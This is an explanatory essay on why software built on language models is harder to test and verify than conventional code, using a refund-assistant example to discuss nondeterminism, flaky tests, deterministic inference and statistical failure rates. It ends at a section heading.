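# Why AI tools are harder to verify than conventional software

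## How conventional software is verified and what a language-model tool adds

Software verification means establishing that a program does what its makers intend. Conventional software follows rules written by a programmer, and developers verify it mostly by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with known correct ones. Here, an AI tool means a program that uses a language model for part of its work. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers test AI tools too, but they can conclude less from a passed test. Comparing a conventional version of a small program with one that uses a language model shows why.

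An online shop might use a refund assistant that reads a customer's email, applies the shop's written refund policy and drafts a reply. Under the policy, a customer who writes within 30 days of delivery gets a full refund for an unopened item and store credit for an opened one. After 30 days, the shop offers neither.

### The assistant as hand-written rules

In the first version, a programmer writes code that searches the email for an order number and words such as "opened", looks up the delivery date, counts the days and picks one of three reply templates.

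The programmer needs a specification to write that code, meaning a statement of what the program must do that is exact enough to decide whether a given output is right. The shop's policy is nearly a specification, but it leaves open whether the day of delivery counts as day zero or day one. Somebody has to settle that before anyone can judge an answer for the last day.

A test also needs an oracle, which is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Here the oracle is an expected value that the programmer works out by hand. If an unopened item was delivered on 1 March, an email that arrives on 31 March falls on day 30 and should get the refund template, while one that arrives on 1 April should get the refusal. An assertion is the line of test code that compares the expected value with the actual output and fails the test if they differ.

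The programmer keeps these tests as regression tests and runs them again after every change to check that what worked before still works. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two engineers at Google, say a key assumption behind regression tests is that a test either always passes or always fails if nothing has changed. Developers also pin versions to keep things from changing unnoticed. The refund code probably relies on somebody else's library for date arithmetic, and the programmer records the exact release so that next month's build uses the same code as today's.

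Together, these habits let developers infer that if the code passed its tests and neither it nor anything it depends on has changed, the program still behaves as it did. They don't need to run the assistant again on Tuesday to check that Monday's results still hold.

### Where that inference fails in ordinary software

Programmers knew about the biggest gap in verification long before language models: tests can cover only a negligible fraction of the cases a system might have to handle. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gave the example of a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

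People tend to quote the remark without Dijkstra's argument about black boxes. He argued that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs can only sample a program's behavior, and that the way around this is to look at the structure inside. In the refund rule, a tester who reads the code finds a single comparison with the number 30, so tests at 30 and 31 days are also good evidence of what happens on day 12 and day 400. For a rule this small, the remark is too strong, because a developer can test a function with finitely many inputs on all of them, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Ten years of possible delays, for opened and unopened items, come to about 7,300 cases, which a laptop can test almost at once. The code that searches the email can't be tested on every input, because customers can write anything.

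Formal proof goes further than testing. A programmer states a property mathematically, and a proof checker confirms that the code has it for every input the statement covers. The seL4 project has proved that the binary code of its operating-system kernel does what an abstract specification describes and nothing more, though the project warns that a proof establishes what its writers stated, which may not be what they wanted. Proofs may also cover only part of a system. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes 105 million runs on hostile inputs against a compression program with proofs in the language Lean. The runs found no memory errors in the proved code, but they found two bugs outside it, one in a file parser that had no proofs and one in Lean's own runtime. The proof checker can also have bugs. Openwall (2026) reported that in July 2026 a bug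 in Lean's checker let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem.

An unchanged test may also give different results from one run to the next. Developers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on the same code. Micco's *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (2016) reported a flaky result in about 1.5% of all test runs at Google. Almost 16% of the company's tests had some flakiness, and about 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. A typical project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before release, so around 15 would fail because of flakiness alone. Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* attributes as much as 21% of failed main builds in one large code base to flaky tests, and more than 150,000 wasted developer hours a year in another. In OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform, *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao,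 Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that flaky tests shared between projects affected 55% of its hundreds of projects.

Most of this flakiness comes from timing and the test environment. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) sorted 559 reports of flaky tests that developers of the database SAP HANA had fixed. Concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once and finish in varying order, accounted for 23% and timeouts for 16%. Random values accounted for four reports and limited numerical precision for one. It is encouraging that these faults were found and repaired, but the sample contains only repaired cases. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests of whole systems, and for 58% of them the test code and log together did not reveal the cause.

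Unchanged code can also start to behave differently when something around it changes. On 18 November 2025, much of the web traffic passing through Cloudflare's network failed for about three hours. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions, after which a routine query returned duplicate rows and a configuration file doubled in size. The software that routes the traffic crashed because the new file exceeded its size limit. Pinning the software's version would not have prevented the crash, because the change arrived as data. Still, engineers could identify the change, restore an older copy of the file and confirm that the errors stopped.

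Even when conventional software has passed its tests and nothing has changed, it may no longer work. But its developers can usually read the code, hope to trace the fault, and restore an earlier state.

### The assistant on a language model

In the second version, a language model takes over the reading, the decision and the writing. The model consists mainly of weights, typically billions of numbers that its developer fixed in training. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software running the model uses the weights and the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

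How it picks depends on a setting called temperature, written T, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. If token i has a raw score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that only two tokens can follow "Your request has been": "approved", with a score of 2, and "declined", with a score of 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, "approved" has a probability of 0.88. This falls to 0.73 at T = 2 and rises to 0.98 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, so a temperature of zero should make the model repeatable, but in practice it only comes close. Berndt and colleagues had three language models label their bug reports at temperature zero, and asked each model five times about every report. The models gave the same answer at least four times out of five in more than 88% of cases. A date comparison in conventional software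 would have given the same answer all five times in every case.

The shop supplies the system prompt, standing instructions that contain the refund policy and perhaps a note on tone. The system prompt, the customer's email, the order record and any earlier messages make up the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. Ordinary code, called the harness, assembles the context and sends it to a hosted endpoint, a network address at which a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model. The harness also handles the response, for instance by holding any refund above 200 euros for a person to approve. The model name in the request may refer to one fixed version or to whichever version the provider currently prefers.

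| Part | Role in the refund assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the tokens so far into next-token probabilities | Provider |
| Temperature | Sets how far the choice of token may stray from the most probable | Owner, where the provider offers the setting |
| System prompt | Holds the refund policy and instructions on tone | Owner |
| Context | Holds everything the model receives for one reply | Owner assembles it, customers write part of it |
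| Harness | Fetches the order, sends the request, checks the reply | Owner |
| Hosted endpoint | Runs the model on the provider's machines | Provider |

A shop can instead download a model with public weights and run it on its own machines, which gives it control of every row. That helps with pinning, but it does not bring back Dijkstra's way out. The weights contain no line that compares a number with 30, so a tester cannot tell from reading them that day 12 and day 20 will get the same treatment. The tester has to send emails and look at the replies.

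### How researchers divide the testing problem

Much of the second version is still ordinary software. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into three layers. The outer shell corresponds to the harness, and the paper keeps conventional tests unchanged there. For example, a unit test can check that the code extracts the order number or retries after a timeout. The middle layer assembles the prompt and the context. The inner core consists of the weights, the method of choosing tokens and the service that runs them. Behaviour gets less predictable and testing gets more expensive from the shell to the core.

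Assertions of the form "expected equals actual" work poorly when the output is free text, because many different replies would be acceptable. Ma and colleagues propose keeping the purpose of a regression test but changing what it compares. In their example, the tester asks a code-writing tool for the same function in 100 different wordings and requires working code for at least 95 of them, whatever its style. They acknowledge that conventional programs can also be non-deterministic, but argue that engineers can usually control this better in conventional programs. The figures on flaky tests only partly support that claim.

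*Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2026) divides the test case, rather than the application, into the software under test, a goal, one or more oracles, and inputs. For the refund assistant, the software under test would be the specific combination of harness, system prompt, model and temperature. Changing any one of them creates a new thing to test, which may behave differently on the same email. The paper's running example is a program that labels bug reports. One of its stated requirements is that the same report gets the same label on every run, which a conventional specification would hardly need to include.

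Their main proposal distinguishes atomic oracles, which judge one output, from aggregated oracles, which collect judgements from repeated runs, reworded inputs or several judges and apply a rule to the collection. The right rule depends on the goal. In a 2025 version of the taxonomy, Dobslaw and colleagues suggested that a test for a required output format should fail on a single violation, while a test for politeness could pass if most runs were polite. None of the six open-source testing frameworks they examined for the 2026 version had a built-in way to combine results from repeated runs of the same input.

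Google's experience counts against Dobslaw and colleagues' further claim that variation on this scale is rarely seen in traditional testing, or rarely handled explicitly where it does occur. Almost one in six of Google's tests showed some flakiness, and the company had an explicit rule for it. Developers could mark a test as flaky, and it would then report a failure only after failing three times in a row, which in effect made it an aggregated oracle. A better contrast is the purpose of the repetition. Google reran tests to find out whether the program was broken despite noise in the results, whereas in the refund assistant the product itself varies. A customer gets one reply from one run, so an oracle that tolerates two bad replies out of three would disregard the failures the shop is trying to measure.

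### Three claims

The case that AI tools are harder to verify than conventional software rests on three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Each describes a difficulty that has a counterpart in conventional software, so it supports the case only if the difficulty is greater for AI tools.

1. **Correctness is a rate.** The refund assistant is right on some proportion of emails and runs, and no single pass settles whether it will be right on the next. Conventional tests are samples too, and some of them are flaky. The claim therefore needs evidence that the variation persists when the owner has fixed everything within the owner's control, and that good behaviour on one email says less about similar emails than it would for readable code.

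2. **Somebody often has to judge the output for quality.** In the rule-built version a person judged the wording as well, but only once, when writing the three templates. The language model writes a new letter every time. What needs testing is how much of that judgement a program can take over, and how far anyone can trust the result.

3. **Behaviour can change although the owner has changed nothing.** A provider may update the model, and prompts, stored memory and conversation history may build up in the context. Cloudflare's outage shows that conventional software is open to this as well. For the claim to set AI tools apart, such changes would have to be more frequent, harder to notice or harder to undo.

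## Why the same input, or nearly the same, gives different outputs

People use "non-determinism" for three separate effects. The software may deliberately pick tokens at random. At temperature zero, where it makes no random picks, rounding differences can still change the reply. And two customers who report the same facts in different words may get different decisions. Strictly, non-determinism means different outputs from the same request, so it covers random picks and rounding but not wording. In *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, da Silveira, Vega Centeno Olivera and colleagues likewise treat randomness and "prompt brittleness" as different threats to an experiment. The effects also have different remedies, so a company that fixes one may still have the others.

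### Picking tokens at random

When only two tokens are in play, the temperature formula simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂) / T))

where p is the probability of the token with score z₁. Only the gap between the scores matters. With the earlier example's probability of 0.88 for "approved", the refund assistant writes "declined" on about 12 runs in 100. Nothing has malfunctioned on those runs. The shop may welcome some variety in the phrasing of its letters, but the same setting also varies the decision.

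Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) measured how temperature affects consistency in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and counted its answers as consistent if at least nine agreed. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was consistent on 79% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 50% at a temperature of 1. Its average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. A benchmark score can therefore stay nearly steady while many individual answers change from run to run. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was still consistent on 94% of questions at a temperature of 1.

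A tool that makes random picks can still be repeatable. Ordinary code generates the picks by turning a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. If the code produces a number between 0 and 1, for example, the assistant might write "approved" whenever that number is below 0.8808, the probability of that word. With the same seed, the number is the same every time. SGLang, an open-source engine for running language models, accepts a seed with each request for this purpose, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*. But the seed doesn't fix the probability that the number is compared with. If the number is 0.8807 and the probability falls from 0.8808 to 0.8806, the customer gets a refusal instead of an approval. The probabilities therefore have to be repeatable too, which is harder to achieve.

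### How rounding changes a reply at temperature zero

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported the results of sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, at temperature zero. The researchers let each reply run to 1,000 tokens and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct.

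The differences start with rounding. A computer stores a floating-point number with a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 makes 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps the equivalent of two to three decimal digits, and they compute many long sums for each token.

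These sums run on a graphics processor, or GPU, where small programs called kernels divide the work among many cores. If the server has plenty of requests to process together, each core can add up a whole sum from beginning to end. If it has only a few, giving each core a whole sum would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, has several cores add one piece each, and then combines the subtotals. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions.

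A server's batch size, the number of requests it processes together, depends on how many other people are using the service. The shop's email might share a batch with sixty other requests at noon and with two at three in the morning. The number of other requests, but not their content, affects how the kernel groups the sums for the shop's email. Stored work has a similar effect. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that an engine that reads 150 tokens at once groups the sums differently from one that reads 100 and then generates the other 50.

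The resulting errors are tiny and usually make no difference, because the top token leads by a wide margin. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words' scores shrank from 0.125 to almost zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so if the scores were in that range, rounding one of them to a neighbouring number would have been enough to close the gap. Once one token differs, the model calculates every later token from a different text, and there is no particular reason for the two replies to converge again.

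The calculations that produce a token normally add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which GPU cores finish first. Some kernels do add numbers in the order in which cores finish, but they normally aren't needed, because programmers have found fast ways to combine subtotals in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects what it calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, which says that outputs vary because cores finish, and so add their numbers, in an unpredictable order. Many developers had accepted this explanation. Willison (2025), a developer who writes about language models, had been led to believe it "like many others". The lab's researchers multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result down to the last bit. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same replies. The replies look random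 to customers only because they can't see the rest of the batch.

The researchers then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman texts were then identical. The cores were still working concurrently, so their unpredictable finishing order can't have caused the 80 different texts.

### How many answers change

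Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the mistaken account with a passage from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Their measurements don't depend on that account, because the team varied the set-up, running four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size.

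The largest swings were in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the competition problems of AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. The gap between the best and worst set-ups must have been larger, although the abstract's phrase "up to 9% variation" sounds like a description of that gap. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, however, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 points. On the larger test MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, even though more than 90% of its replies diverged between set-ups. Most of the divergences evidently did not change the final answer or cancelled out in the average.

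Longer output probably explains much of why reasoning models diverge more. Suppose, for illustration, that each token independently has a one in a thousand chance of flipping. A 100-token letter then has a 9.5% chance of containing a flip, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning have a 63% chance. Owners can't always turn the reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that tries to switch off the model's thinking returns an error.

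In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran each test question 50 times alongside randomly chosen other questions, on four models and four types of GPU. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. Nearly all the movement was in tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The raw scores varied by about the same amount whatever the probability, so the difference comes from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. With two tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of either one by p(1 − p)/T times as much, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, this factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so the same rounding error changes the probability about 13 times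 as much in the first case.

Rounding is therefore unlikely to affect the refund assistant's reply to an email on day 12 about a sealed box. It could well affect the reply to a customer who opened the outer carton but not the bag inside, since the policy doesn't cover that case and the model may give two answers nearly equal probabilities. A near-tie between harmless alternatives, such as "Thanks" and "Thank you", can also matter if the choice changes the rest of the letter. Fu and colleagues suggest that testers could find these weak points from the probabilities of a single run, without hundreds of repetitions. Near-ties can also help detect when a provider has changed its model.

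Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches. But at each batch size, Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch on one GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs. Neither result shows whether a quiet server or a busy one is safer for testing.

Server traffic alone can change a model's final answers, not just their phrasing. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. We can't assume the same rate for refund emails, where the replies are shorter and the decisions less like arithmetic, but it is too large to dismiss as minor differences in wording.

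### Deterministic modes and their price

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can now turn off most of this variation. SGLang has a deterministic mode, and so does vLLM, another widely used open-source engine. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as in beta and lists the hardware and models on which developers have validated it. The mode also works at temperatures above zero if the user sets a seed.

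Deterministic inference is slower, though estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab had a small model write 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens on one GPU. This took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, also with a small model. The slowdown can be greater in larger deployments. Xin and colleagues tested models of 30 and 70 billion parameters on four GPUs and found that each output token could take up to 6.3 times as long as normal in SGLang's deterministic mode and up to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations cut the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%.

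Deterministic inference causes a worse slowdown when requests share a server. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slow kernels and cut the batch's throughput by 56%. That gives a provider with thousands of customers a clear reason not to offer deterministic inference. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described its use as largely confined to debugging and verification.

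Making outputs repeatable now slows models down less, however. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the code selects among kernels according to the batch. Their system keeps the fast kernels but fixes the selection in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. If this holds up in ordinary use, the slowdown will no longer be a good reason for a provider to leave outputs unrepeatable.

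Existing deterministic modes also have gaps. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that vLLM and SGLang produced for the same text under different conditions. On Llama3.1-8B, the scores from vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, every deterministic configuration of both engines produced mismatches of every kind the researchers tested. In one vLLM configuration, none of 90 comparisons matched when the engine divided a prompt into different portions. Mismatched scores don't necessarily change the generated text, and Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of validated models. But an owner who switches on a deterministic mode should check that it works for their model.

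Changing the hardware can also break repeatability. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test multiplications on three types of GPU. With the manufacturer's own kernels, none of the multiplications gave the same bits on all three types. Kernels that the researchers wrote to follow one fixed order gave the same bits on all three.

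A company that uses a hosted endpoint has much less control, and may not even be able to turn off the random picks. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, temperature and two related settings "are no longer supported and will be ignored" on that model. A developer who sets the temperature to zero gets no error message, but the setting has no effect. OpenRouter records the same removal for Claude Opus 4.7. On such models, outputs still vary after the owner has fixed everything they can. On a downloaded model they need not, so this part of the difficulty has more to do with who runs the model than with language models as such.

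### Why one email cannot stand for similar ones

A deterministic assistant would always give the same reply to the same email, but it might answer the same request differently when another customer words it differently. Testers of conventional software handle varied inputs by dividing them into classes that the program should treat alike and testing one or two members of each. This method, called equivalence partitioning, works for the hand-written refund rule because the tester can see in the code which inputs go through the same comparison.

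In the language-model version, "I haven't opened it" and "still sealed" become different tokens, so all the later calculations use different numbers. Training makes both likely to lead to the same decision, but a tester can't confirm that by reading the weights. A pass for one wording is much weaker evidence about other wordings than a pass for one number of days is about other numbers.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and separators, and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. That model is now several generations old and the figure is the extreme of many trials, so it is a poor guide to what a shop would see today.

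Measurements from 2026 of the effect of rewording are mixed. In a test close to the refund assistant's situation, *KairosAgent* (2026) reworded the tool-use policy in a forecasting system's system prompt. Accuracy changed by +0.17, −1.95 and +1.71 percentage points in three subject areas. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about which of two things to attend to first in an emergency, and found no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models.

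Other results suggest that wording does affect scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examined models of up to 120 billion parameters on multiple-choice tests in English and Spanish. Allowing for several phrasings of each answer brought the scores in the two languages closer together, so part of the apparent gap in ability had come from wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement when models that score other models' output received reworded instructions. However, human annotators rated the reworded instructions only 76 out of 100 for equivalence on average, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning.

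The reassuring results are averages, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. If rewording the policy turns ten wrong decisions into right ones and twelve right ones into wrong ones out of 100, accuracy drops by two points, but 22 customers get a different decision. Average accuracy is the right measure for comparing two versions of the shop's system prompt, but whether the result of testing one email holds for similar emails depends on how many individual decisions change.

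*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) is unusual in measuring the effects of repetition, rewording and temperature side by side. For GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, the number of distinct texts was 24% of the number of runs when the prompts were identical and 57% when they were slightly reworded. At a temperature of 0.7, it was 99% even with identical prompts. The order of these effects is more trustworthy than their size, because Nicholson tested only two small models and described one of them inconsistently. The study also counted any changed word as a new text, so the figures show how often a tool's wording would differ rather than how often its decision would.

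### Testing relations between replies

Testers can work with this sensitivity by checking how replies relate to one another. In metamorphic testing, a tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should. The method comes from conventional software, where it helps when nobody knows the right answer in advance. A tester may not know the sine of an angle x, but can still check that the program returns the same value for x and for 180° − x.

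For the refund assistant, a tester might start with an email about an unopened item that arrives on day 30 and make these changes one at a time.

| Change | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|
| Give the customer a different name | None |
| Replace "I haven't opened it" with "still sealed" | None |
| Move the delivery and the email a week later together | None |
| Say that the item has been opened | Refund becomes store credit |
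| Let the email arrive a day later | Refund becomes refusal |

A program can generate hundreds of such pairs from a shop's old emails, and nobody has to write down the right decision for each one. This makes it practical to test many slight variations of a case instead of relying on a single version.

An assistant that refused everybody would still pass every check that expects no change. One that allowed 35 days would pass every row except the last, and that row catches the error only because the tester has already worked out where the limit falls, as a conventional tester would. So metamorphic testing reduces the need for an oracle but doesn't remove it.

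Random variation also complicates the comparison. Suppose the assistant approves the original email in 95% of runs and the reworded one in 60%. One run of each would give different decisions only 41% of the time, so a tester who compared a single pair would miss a serious fault 59% of the time. If both emails had an approval rate of 95%, a single pair would still disagree 9.5% of the time, raising a false alarm. Testers therefore have to run each version several times and compare the approval rates, using what Dobslaw and colleagues call an aggregated oracle. They need statistics to work out how many runs are enough.

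The tester also has to make sure that a rewording hasn't changed the facts. For example, "I've only looked at it" is not a safe substitute for "I haven't opened it". In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, one model rewrote 285 questions under instructions to keep every number, option and physical detail. Two other models then independently judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers discarded a rewrite if either model objected on any count. They lost 23 questions this way, and found no changes of meaning in 50 rewrites that they checked themselves. Even simple rewording therefore takes a fair amount of work, and the procedure relies on other language models.

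### Whether varying outputs rule out verification

A single passed test is weaker evidence that an AI tool works when the next run may give a different output. But this variation doesn't by itself make the tool impossible to verify, because repeating an output is not the same as being right.

If the assistant is deterministic, a(x), the probability that its reply to email x is acceptable, is either 0 or 1, but determinism doesn't guarantee that it is 1. For example, a deterministic assistant that counts the day of delivery as day one will wrongly refuse every customer who writes on day 30. Qin and colleagues wrote an engine with computer-checked proofs that a request's scores don't depend on batching or stored work, which is about as strong as conventional verification gets. But they note that a system could meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong output.

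Models often give wrong answers consistently. At a temperature of 0.3, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model tested by Pinhanez and colleagues gave consistent answers to 98% of questions, and consistent but wrong answers to 18% of all questions. For Mixtral 8x7B, the figures were 99% and 29%. Asking these models again, or taking a majority vote, would correct very few of their errors. Agreement between runs is a better sign of correctness when a model is unstable. At a temperature of 1, a small Llama model was right 43% of the time overall, but 94% of the time on the 11% of questions it answered consistently.

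A tool can be correct without being deterministic. Some conventional programs also take random steps. One common sorting method picks the dividing elements at random, and testers just check that the list comes out in order. Similarly, the refund assistant could write a thousand different letters to the same customer, all of which grant the refund, name the right order and promise nothing the shop won't do. Then a(x) is 1 although no two letters match. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are also different outputs that can both be acceptable. Variation is a fault only when it makes some replies acceptable and others unacceptable. To check for that, the shop needs a specification that describes a whole set of acceptable letters.

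Still, determinism changes the kind of failure the shop has to look for. Suppose one assistant always mishandles the same 5 emails in 100, and another mishandles any email 5% of the time. Over many emails, they fail equally often. Running the deterministic assistant once on each email finds all five failures for the developer to work on, but a customer who writes one of those emails will get a wrong answer every time they send it. With the varying assistant, one correct answer to an email doesn't show that the next will be correct, though a customer who gets a wrong answer will probably get the right one by trying again.

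Reproducibility is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a customer complains about a refusal on day 29, a developer who can reproduce it can change the system prompt or the email one sentence at a time until the decision changes. Without reproducibility, the fault may not reappear, as with a flaky test. Cooper and colleagues also mention regression testing, because identical outputs let developers separate real changes in behaviour from numerical noise. This helps most when the shop has changed only the harness. After an edit to the system prompt, many letters will differ harmlessly, and someone still has to decide which differences matter.

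Cooper and colleagues say that finance, healthcare and law must be able to replay a model's exact response for audits. A stored copy of the letter proves what the shop told the customer, but a replay also lets an auditor test what would have happened with a different input, for instance whether the same email under a different name would have got the refund. Pinhanez and colleagues write that in many countries, giving different answers to customers with identical questions counts as deception or discrimination. They name no law, but a shop would struggle to justify treating two customers with the same complaint differently because the server was busier when one of them wrote.

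A replay also needs the exact input, which may include text that software added automatically. The standard template for Llama 3.2, for example, inserts the current date into the system prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that when their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone made the replies to as many as 37.6% of prompts diverge. The effect looked exactly like a hardware difference until they held the date constant. A shop that stores only its customers' emails and its own replies would not have enough to repeat the run.

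## Correctness as a failure rate and what a set of tests can show

When nobody can read a tool's decision rule and one good reply doesn't guarantee the next, the practical way to check the tool is to run it many times and count the bad replies. Whether a shop's refund assistant works then becomes a statistical question about how often it fails, on which emails, and how sure the shop can be of those estimates.

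### What a failure rate is

A tool's failure rate is the probability that its output is unacceptable on an input from a stated population. If a(x) is again the probability that the reply to email x is acceptable, then

failure rate = 1 − (average of a(x) over the population)

Chance affects both which email a customer sends and which of many possible replies the model writes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent, an AI tool that takes actions as well as writing text, with only two possible tasks. It succeeds at the hard task 20% of the time and at the easy one 80% of the time. If three quarters of requests are for the hard task, its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. If three quarters are for the easy task, the rate is 65%, although the agent is the same.

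Real differences between populations can be just as large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. The model Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% of its attempts at the retail tasks but only 41% at a bank's internal IT support tasks. A success rate of 82% therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

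Each reply is either right or wrong. A customer who writes on day 30 and gets a refusal has received a wrong letter, however often the assistant is right. Correctness is still statistical for the shop, because it has to decide whether to use the assistant before most of the letters are written, when it can only have a probability that each one will be right.

Conventional programs also have failure rates. For the hand-written refund rule, a(x) is 0 or 1 for every email, so the failure rate is the share of emails that the rule gets wrong. But a passing test establishes more about this rule than about an AI tool, because the result holds for every later run and the code shows which other emails get the same treatment.

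### How many tests give how much certainty

Suppose the shop picks 100 past emails at random, runs each one once, and finds 90 of the replies acceptable. Developers call such a set of scored inputs an evaluation. Its standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true success rate. For results that are either pass or fail, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

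standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score and n the number of independent cases. Here it comes to √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 84% to 96%. Intervals constructed this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. The assistant could easily be failing 4 customers in 100, or 16. Halving the standard error would take 400 emails.

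This formula breaks down when nothing fails. If all of 20 replies are acceptable, s is 1 and the standard error is zero, as if 20 emails had proved the assistant perfect. A better approach is to work out how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If the failure rate is q, then n independent runs all pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

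q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

One failure among 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A shop that receives 100 emails a day would have to check every reply for ten months, and find none wrong, to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The runs also have to be independent draws from the population. Running a single email 300 times bounds the failure rate for that email only.

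Requiring every regression test to pass is also impractical. If a suite has 50 tests and the assistant passes each one 98% of the time, it passes all of them in 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of runs, so the suite would fail almost two times out of three even if nothing had changed. To get a clean run 95% of the time, the assistant would have to pass each test 99.9% of the time. The owner therefore has to decide what failure rate is acceptable for each email.

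### Variation between emails and variation between runs

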